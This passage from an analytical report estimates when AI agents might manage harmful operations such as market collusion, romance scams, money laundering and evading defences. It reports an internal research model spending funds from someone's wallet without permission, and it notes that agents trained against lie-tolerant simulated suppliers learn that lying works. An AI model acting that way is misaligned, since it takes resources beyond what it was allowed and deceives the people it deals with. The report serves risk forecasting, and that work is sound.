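The agents kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. Fish and colleagues restarted GPT-4 runs from earlier points, replacing an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had without the change. In theory, an agent that gives less weight to future profits should be more willing to undercut its rival, but telling agents to prefer early profits had almost no effect. Their reluctance to undercut may therefore be a habit learned in training rather than a calculation about what the rival will do.

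These results count against a simple version of the forecast. The task scores 2 for parties because each seller must keep adjusting to the other, yet models from 2023 could already do it. Each agent only had to react to a number it saw every round, and its rival did not have to agree to anything, answer a question or keep a promise. The parties score does not distinguish this kind of adjustment from negotiation with a landlord, which is much harder.

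The experiment also involved only two sellers, and no new ones entered. When only one agent's instructions mentioned that lower prices sell more, that agent charged less and earned more than the other, although both still did better than under ordinary competition. A real market with many sellers is more likely to contain one that keeps undercutting the rest.

### Why a daily result can teach very little

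A trading agent also sees a result every day, or even every second, but that result is mostly luck. Suppose an agent's advantage earns it an average of 0.05% a day, while random price movements change its daily result by about 1% in either direction. It would make money on about 52% of days, compared with 50% for an agent with no advantage.

After $n$ days, the uncertainty in the agent's average daily result, called the standard error, is 1% divided by $\sqrt{n}$. For the advantage to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a result seriously, the agent needs

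$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 1\%}{0.05\%}\right)^2 = 1{,}600 \text{ trading days},$$

which is more than six years. Even then, bad luck would keep its average below the threshold about half the time. An 80% chance of passing it would take almost 13 years.

Checking the results more often doesn't help. If the agent checks its profit 100 times a day, each interval has a hundredth of the daily advantage but a tenth of the daily noise. It would then need 160,000 intervals, which still take 1,600 days. Only an informative sign ends the delay, so a strategy like this one scores 2 however fast prices change.

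An agent that could make 100 unrelated trades a day, each with the same advantage and noise, would need only 16 days to detect that advantage. Some firms that make huge numbers of small, quick trades come closer to this, but prices often move together, so many trades that look separate are the same bet. An agent can also test a strategy on old prices within seconds. But if it tests 1,000 worthless strategies, about 23 will pass the two-standard-error threshold by luck, and a language model may already have read what those prices did next.

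Trading contests between models are hard to interpret for the same reason. In Alpha Arena, which the company Nof1 ran in late 2025, six models each traded cryptocurrency derivatives with \$10,000 of real money for about two and a half weeks. Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and GPT-5 lost about 63%. Even with the modest noise in the example above, luck would typically move a result by about 4% over 17 days, almost five times the expected gain from the advantage. The contestants also traded with borrowed money, which magnifies the effect of luck. Qwen's gain is therefore weak evidence of skill. GPT-5's loss is more informative, because an agent has to take very large risks to lose that much in so short a time.

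Dou and colleagues studied how noise affects what trading programs learn from each other. The programs used fairly simple learning algorithms, not language models. In each round of the simulation, a few programs knew an asset's true value and chose how much to trade. If they all traded cautiously, the price revealed less of what they knew and they made more money together. Other simulated traders added noise by buying and selling at random.

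Each program kept a table with an estimate of how good each action was in each situation. After acting, it updated the relevant estimate $Q$:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(\pi + \rho V),$$

where $\pi$ is the profit just made, $V$ is the estimated value of the situation that followed, $\rho$ is the weight on the future and $\alpha$ sets how much one new result counts.

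When there was little noise, the price showed whether the programs had traded cautiously in the previous round. They learned to stay cautious after moderate price movements and to trade aggressively for a while after large ones. This punished any program that stopped trading cautiously, although none of them had a concept of punishment.

With a lot of noise, the programs could no longer tell from the price what the others had done, and this form of cooperation broke down. They still ended up trading cautiously, but for a different reason. If an aggressive trade met bad luck and caused a large loss, the program lowered its estimate of that action and rarely tried it again, so the estimate stayed too low. After a lucky aggressive trade, the estimate was too high at first, but the program repeated the action and corrected it. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", in contrast to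 the "artificial intelligence" of the low-noise case.

The programs received a result after every round in both cases, but they learned how the others behaved only when noise was low. The noisy case also shows that the five-part score can miss harm. Cooperation in a noisy market would score 2 on delay, 2 on density and 8 overall, and the programs never learned to do it. Other investors still got worse prices, because the programs all made the same mistake, which had the same effect as a conspiracy.

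Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that "collusion" is the wrong word when the programs have no agreement and no intent. This objection to the word is reasonable, and it matters more to a court than to the investors. It also limits what the noisy result can show about capability, because making a profitable mistake isn't evidence of skill.

Market manipulation means deliberately giving other traders a false impression of an asset's value or of how many people want to buy or sell it. In 2020, the researcher Takanobu Mizuta showed in a simulated market that a learning program could discover manipulation as a way to make money without being told about it. But the simulation had no investigators, so it tested only the part of the task with fast feedback. A manipulator sees the price move within seconds but may wait months to learn whether an exchange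 or regulator has noticed the pattern. Other traders may also recognise the manipulation and trade against it.

### Fraud by conversation

Fraud by mass messaging has a much easier structure than trading. Each recipient either responds or doesn't, mostly without affecting the others, so a sender who reaches a million people gets a million nearly independent results and loses almost nothing on each failure.

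Long confidence frauds should be harder, because the victim has to trust the fraudster for weeks. In a romance-baiting scam, the fraudster builds a close relationship by text and then persuades the victim to put money into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations in Southeast Asia, many of whom had been trafficked and forced to take part. In one division of about 300 people, 87% found victims and won their trust. The rest were managers and specialists who took the money, laundered it and ran the technology.

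All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate messages, improve their style and draft replies. None described an operation that had fully automated the trust-building stage. The insiders said the main barrier was cost, because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model.

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an agent could do this stage itself. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with a person who had six hours of training and an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with help from GPT-4o. The volunteers believed both partners were human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers did so for the agent and four for the person. Volunteers also reported more trust in the agent and sent it at least 70% of their messages.

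The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the agent recommended a productivity app and the people recommended a puzzle app, and some volunteers may have preferred one kind of app. The human partners were not experienced fraudsters. The researchers also asked volunteers to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, so the agent never had to keep the attention of someone who could ignore it. Asking someone to install a free app is also a much smaller request than asking them to hand over their savings.

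Even so, the agent kept up a relationship for a week while running on models that are now old. The researchers wrote its life story and daily agenda and monitored the chats, but it conducted the conversations itself. Frequent feedback probably helped it. A long fraud may take months to succeed or fail, but every reply gives some sign of whether the other person is interested, bored or suspicious. Mistakes were also easy to repair, and a simple apology was enough when the agent forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself twice. Agents will therefore probably manage trust-building earlier than the score of 7 for the whole fraud suggests.

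Agents may not manage the later stages of these scams until much later. Insiders consistently said that gangs gave the final request for money to their most skilled people, because one mistake could waste weeks of work. These specialists had to improvise when a victim resisted, keep the fake investment site working, and move the money. Nobody has published a comparable test of an agent at this stage, and it would be hard to run one ethically.

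Delay can also make fraud harder to detect. Gressel and colleagues tested three commercial content filters on 250 artificial romance-baiting conversations, and none correctly identified any of them. Meta's filter caught 97.6% of artificial tax scams, which contain threats and urgent demands. A romance scam consists mostly of friendly messages, so a filter that checks them one at a time has nothing to flag until the request for money.

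Police and regulators have mostly described people using AI as a tool. In early 2024, Hong Kong police reported that an employee transferred about HK\$200 million after a video meeting in which the other participants were fake. That November, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, warned that banks were reporting more suspected deepfakes, particularly forged identity documents. Both reports are evidence of assisted capability, because neither described an agent that chose a victim, ran the fraud and collected the money by itself.

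### Banks, identity checks and accomplices

Banks must verify their customers' identities, so an agent that wants an account needs a convincing false identity or a real person willing to lend theirs. The identity check may give fast feedback, since the bank either opens the account or refuses. But the bank keeps monitoring the account, and in many countries the law forbids it to tell customers that it has reported them. A launderer who hears nothing can't tell whether the bank is satisfied or the police are waiting for the next transfer, just as an intruder hiding in a computer network can't tell whether it has been detected.

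An accomplice who holds the account solves the identity problem, but they can keep the money, lose their nerve or talk to the police. People who launder money can use family ties, reputation or threats to keep their helpers loyal, while an agent acting alone has few of these. Each transfer also leaves a record that may connect it to all the earlier ones, so one careless helper can expose the whole chain.

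Laundering is still common. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that criminals have moved more than \$75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years. An agent might pay an existing launderer, but it would need to find one, judge whether to trust them, and have some recourse if they kept all the money. Small sums would be easier because the agent could afford to lose some of them.

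An agent may not need ordinary money or a bank if the seller accepts digital money. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, describes a small example. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal research model to update a cryptocurrency trading app. The model failed to get free tokens for a test network, so it paid the fees from somebody's funded wallet without permission. Because the tokens had little real value, the incident is better evidence of what an agent may be willing to do than of how much it could steal. But the agent needed no bank account or accomplice, because it spent the tokens on the same network where it got them.

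Money from larger thefts would be harder to spend this way. The blockchain keeps a public record of where stolen money goes, exchanges can refuse to accept it, and the companies behind some digital currencies can freeze it. An agent that stole \$35 million might be able to buy computing time with a small part of it but still need banks and accomplices to use the rest.

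## How quickly could the slower domains catch up?

An agent that can already steal digital money may later learn to launder it. The delay depends on how far its skill at laundering lags behind its skill at theft and how fast its laundering improves, and nobody has measured either. In domains where researchers have estimated time horizons, though, a short calculation can convert a gap in ability into an estimated delay in months.

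### From a gap in level to a gap in time

Suppose agents have a time horizon of 5 hours in one domain and only 3 minutes in another, which is 100 times shorter. If the slower domain's horizon doubles every $d$ months and the ratio between the two is $R$, the slower domain will reach 5 hours after

$$\text{lag} = d \times \log_2 R$$

months. A ratio of 100 is about 6.6 doublings. The lag is therefore about 27 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and 47 months if it doubles every seven. If both domains grow at the same rate, the slower one stays that far behind for good, however fast both improve.

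Computer use allows a rough check. METR estimated that in March 2025 agents' horizons for using a computer through its screen or web pages were about 50 times shorter than for software and reasoning, which put them about two years behind. From then to mid-2026, a two-minute horizon would have grown to about 27 minutes if it doubled every four months, or about 9 minutes if it doubled every seven. The OSWORLD 2.0 results from mid-2026 fit both rates, because the best agents usually completed two-minute tasks but mostly failed at harder ones of up to 45 minutes.

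Errors in the horizons have a fairly small effect on the estimated lag. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which would move a 27-month lag by less than three months.

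Some doublings are also easier than others, as Fithian found for software tasks of two to thirty minutes. An agent going from 3 minutes to 5 hours is halfway through the doublings at 30 minutes, so it might complete the first half quickly and then slow down. Nobody knows whether other domains have a similar range of easier doublings.

The main problem with the estimate is that domains improve at different rates. METR's doubling times ranged from about 3 months for contest mathematics to about 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. At 20 months per doubling, a domain would take 11 years to reach a horizon a hundred times longer than its current one. The leading domain also keeps improving. If its horizon doubles every four months and the lagging domain's doubles every seven, a hundredfold gap grows to 244-fold within a year. Even if the lagging domain's horizon doubled every three months,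 it would reach the leader's present horizon in 20 months but need more than six years to catch up.

METR had too few domains with short horizons to tell whether such domains catch up or stagnate. Its 2025 test found similar progress on tidy and slightly messy tasks, but newer evidence from inside AI companies suggests slower progress on their own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons that benchmarks imply with those OpenAI and Google measured internally. At 80% reliability, the benchmark horizon for the same models was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicted.

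Both of Naam's figures concern AI research and programming, so a difference in subject can't explain the gap. But Naam had to estimate the benchmark horizons from a general index of model ability, and a poor conversion would distort the ratios. Some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible. Employees may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

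AI models show signs of improving at work that is hard to check. Newsroom America reports that models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" on METR's evaluation-design tasks, while those of a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Two grades are too few to calculate a growth rate, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

### Simulators and old records

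A simulator that runs 90 days of business in ten minutes lets an agent make about 13,000 attempts in the time one real attempt would take. Training in simulation worked well for the racing drone that beat human champions, because its developers could measure how the real drone flew and correct the simulation. The evidence that it helps with slow business decisions is much weaker. Training in SMB Bench made an agent stick to its decisions, but the gain in profit was within the margin of error.

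People are harder to simulate than drones. If simulated suppliers are more tolerant of lies than real ones, as in Vending-Bench 2, an agent will learn that lying works better than it does, however many attempts it makes.

Suppose an agent tries 1,000 plans in a simulator and picks the best. If simulated and real results have a correlation of 0.9, the chosen plan should turn out about 2.9 standard deviations better than the average plan. At a correlation of 0.3, the advantage falls to about 1.0. The agent would then do slightly better by trying five plans in the real world and keeping the best, for an expected advantage of 1.2. These figures assume that results follow a bell curve and that one real trial shows exactly how good a plan is. Developers can learn the correlation only from real results, so they still have to wait for some.

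Agents can learn from records of past decisions without waiting for results, because the outcomes are already known. LabBench shows that researchers can turn a laboratory's private records into exercises on choosing the next experiment. A company with thousands of finished projects could build far more exercises than the 20 in that test and train agents on them.

Records of past decisions show the results of only the options people chose. If a laboratory ran one experiment and dropped another, its records can't show whether the second would have been better. In SMB Bench, training a model to copy the recorded actions of profitable runs failed badly. Records of secret or criminal work are also a biased sample, since investigators mostly learn about the people they catch. An agent trained on court cases might learn methods that no longer work.

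### Checkable parts and human coordinators

Splitting a project into checkable parts gives the agent quick feedback on each part, even if the whole takes months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) is the best recent evidence. By its own measurements, the company has built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to train larger systems.

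Someone must therefore define the parts and put them together. Passing every check doesn't guarantee a good result either. METR reports that agents perform substantially worse when they are scored on the overall quality of their work instead of by automatic tests. In the restaurant example, an agent could find a sound lease, a popular menu and a well-priced oven, and then discover that the building's electrical supply can't power the oven.

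Projects in which people do the coordination are not autonomous. They could still indirectly speed up progress toward autonomous capability, because each would leave a record of what the people asked for and how they corrected the agent.

The people may also have to do more than coordinate. Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tested six models on the organisation's real work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included the two leading models on Epoch AI's general index, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

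All of these methods would arrive sooner if AI sped up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing research. If the doubling time in the slower domains also halved, from four months to two, the 27-month lag would shrink to 13. That is optimistic, because faster research can produce better simulators but can't shorten the wait for real-world feedback, such as a caterer's wait for customers.

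### What could make the wait longer

A 50% time horizon is a poor guide to operations where one failure ends the attempt. Under Ord's constant-hazard model, an agent reaches 99% reliability only on tasks 1/69 as long as its 50% horizon. Getting from 50% to 99% on the same task therefore takes about six more doublings, or 24 months at one doubling every four months. This delay is almost as long as the lag from a hundredfold gap and would add to it. With the falling hazard that Hamilton estimated (a $k$ of 0.6), the delay would be about 41 months instead of 24.

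These figures extrapolate the curves far beyond the data. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, though it expects those horizons to follow a similar trend. The wait applies to operations such as staying hidden in a particular network, where discovery ends the attempt, but not to an attacker who can tolerate failing nineteen times in twenty.

High reliability is also slow to prove. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 trials without a failure. If each trial lasts 90 days and the trials run one after another, that takes about 74 years. An agent that runs a wholesale business could be tested in 300 separate simulated markets at once, but 300 simultaneous attempts at a secret operation would probably alert the defenders.

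Defenders can lengthen the horizon that an operation requires while agents improve. Suppose better defences double it every eight months, and agents' horizons double every four. The agents then gain only one net doubling every eight months, so closing a hundredfold gap takes 53 months, instead of 27 if defences stayed the same. If the defences improved as fast as the agents, the gap would never close. As defenders adapt, simulators and old records also go out of date.

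The evidence on how much defenders can slow agents is mixed. GPT-6 Astra was barely better than its predecessor at evading defences. It did break into Zero Energy, but no security team was there to respond.

Weak commercial demand may offer less protection than it seems to, because it is a better reason to expect slow progress in secrecy than in coordination. Few legitimate companies would pay to train an agent to hide from investigators, but nearly all would like one that can manage suppliers and staff. METR points out that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that the benchmarks it examined mostly leave out the key skills for both. Once companies find a good way to train agents to manage, agents will also become better at the ordinary organising that a harmful operation needs.

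### Forecasts of capability and forecasts of harm

Few published forecasts cover the same domains in the same terms. Some predict what AI will be able to do, while others predict how much damage it will cause, which also depends on motives and defences.

The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, draws partly on forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, according to the law firm Trowers. Its 2026 edition finds that AI can produce laboratory instructions and help troubleshoot experiments. But it describes the effect on real-world biological risk as highly uncertain, because making biological weapons involves practical barriers, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. This is consistent with AI agents managing biological weapons tasks later than hacking, but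 it doesn't indicate how much later.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that AI capabilities had improved rapidly in every domain tested, with performance in some areas doubling every eight months. The institute has since found faster growth in cyber tasks.

FRI's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI gained several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

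The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts and successful past forecasters every few months. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in mid-2026 the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or \$100 billion in damage by 2050. Participants most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

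That order may reflect factors other than expected AI capability. AI can introduce an error into a power system without being able to attack one, and many more people attempt cybercrime than biological attacks.

The panel's cybercrime forecasts show that harm can grow much more slowly than capability. The FBI recorded nearly \$21 billion in losses in 2025. The median expert expected \$46 billion in 2031 if AI progressed slowly and \$70 billion if it progressed rapidly. Even the higher figure means average growth of about 22% a year, less than the 27% a year between 2022 and 2025. A time horizon that doubles every four months, by contrast, grows eightfold every year.

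Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause severe harm. Multiplying the FRI panel's median answers gives roughly a 16% chance of a major AI-caused event by 2031. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts gave each of 18 kinds of AI risk, out of 24, at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. MIT's definition of catastrophe includes intangible harms, such as the collapse of democratic norms, which probably explains some of the difference. The survey also put cyberattacks and weapons in a single category, so it can't show which the experts expected first.

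### How earlier forecasts did

Some past forecasts can now be partly checked. In 2025, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Agents did so in September 2026. Spread evenly over 15 years, the forecast implies about a 6% chance each year, so the experts probably thought success this early was unlikely.

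| Forecast or assumption | What it concerns | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues: 60% chance of a Millennium Prize solution by 2040 | Capability in mathematics | Solved in 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute: some areas doubling every eight months | Capability, including cyber | Cyber tasks doubled faster |
| METR: horizons of days to weeks may be possible by about 2030, even in slow domains | Capability in several domains | Computer use still below 45 minutes in mid-2026 |
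| Hong, Kleinman and colleagues: laboratory trial planned for 40% success with AI and 19% without | Assisted capability in biology | 5.2% and 6.6% |
| Forecasting Research Institute: cybercrime losses of \$25 billion to \$31 billion in 2026 | Harm | Full-year figure not yet available |

Forecasts about software have also tended to be too slow, as Cotra acknowledged in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year and predicted that this growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. By November 2026, it hadn't clearly slowed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

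Forecasts about physical work or harm often erred the other way, expecting too much or expecting it too soon. The laboratory trial's designers expected far more beginners to succeed than did, a US commission expected a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction by 2013, and forecasters have repeatedly expected household robots too soon. These are only a handful of memorable cases, and the trial's figures were planning assumptions more than predictions, but they are a reason not to shorten every forecast just because AI solved a mathematical problem early.

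### Why assistance may matter first

For a group that can already organise people and run a laboratory but lacks one specialist, the important date is when a model can replace that specialist, not when agents can run the whole project.

In hacking, only five months passed between Anthropic's disclosure of an espionage campaign in which people directed Claude and an agent first completing a simulated attack on a company alone. The gap between helping people and acting alone is probably much longer in biology. As a precaution, Anthropic already treats some models as having crossed its CB-1 threshold for helping people, but agents still choose experiments poorly.

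FRI's biological forecasts also depend mainly on how much AI helps people. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, FRI asked, for example, how the risk in 2028 would change if AI enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to do a difficult piece of laboratory work. The 5.2% success rate in the laboratory trial is below both levels, but that trial used models from mid-2025 and a different set of tasks. Repeating the trial with each new generation of models would give an earlier warning than waiting for an agent to finish such a project alone.
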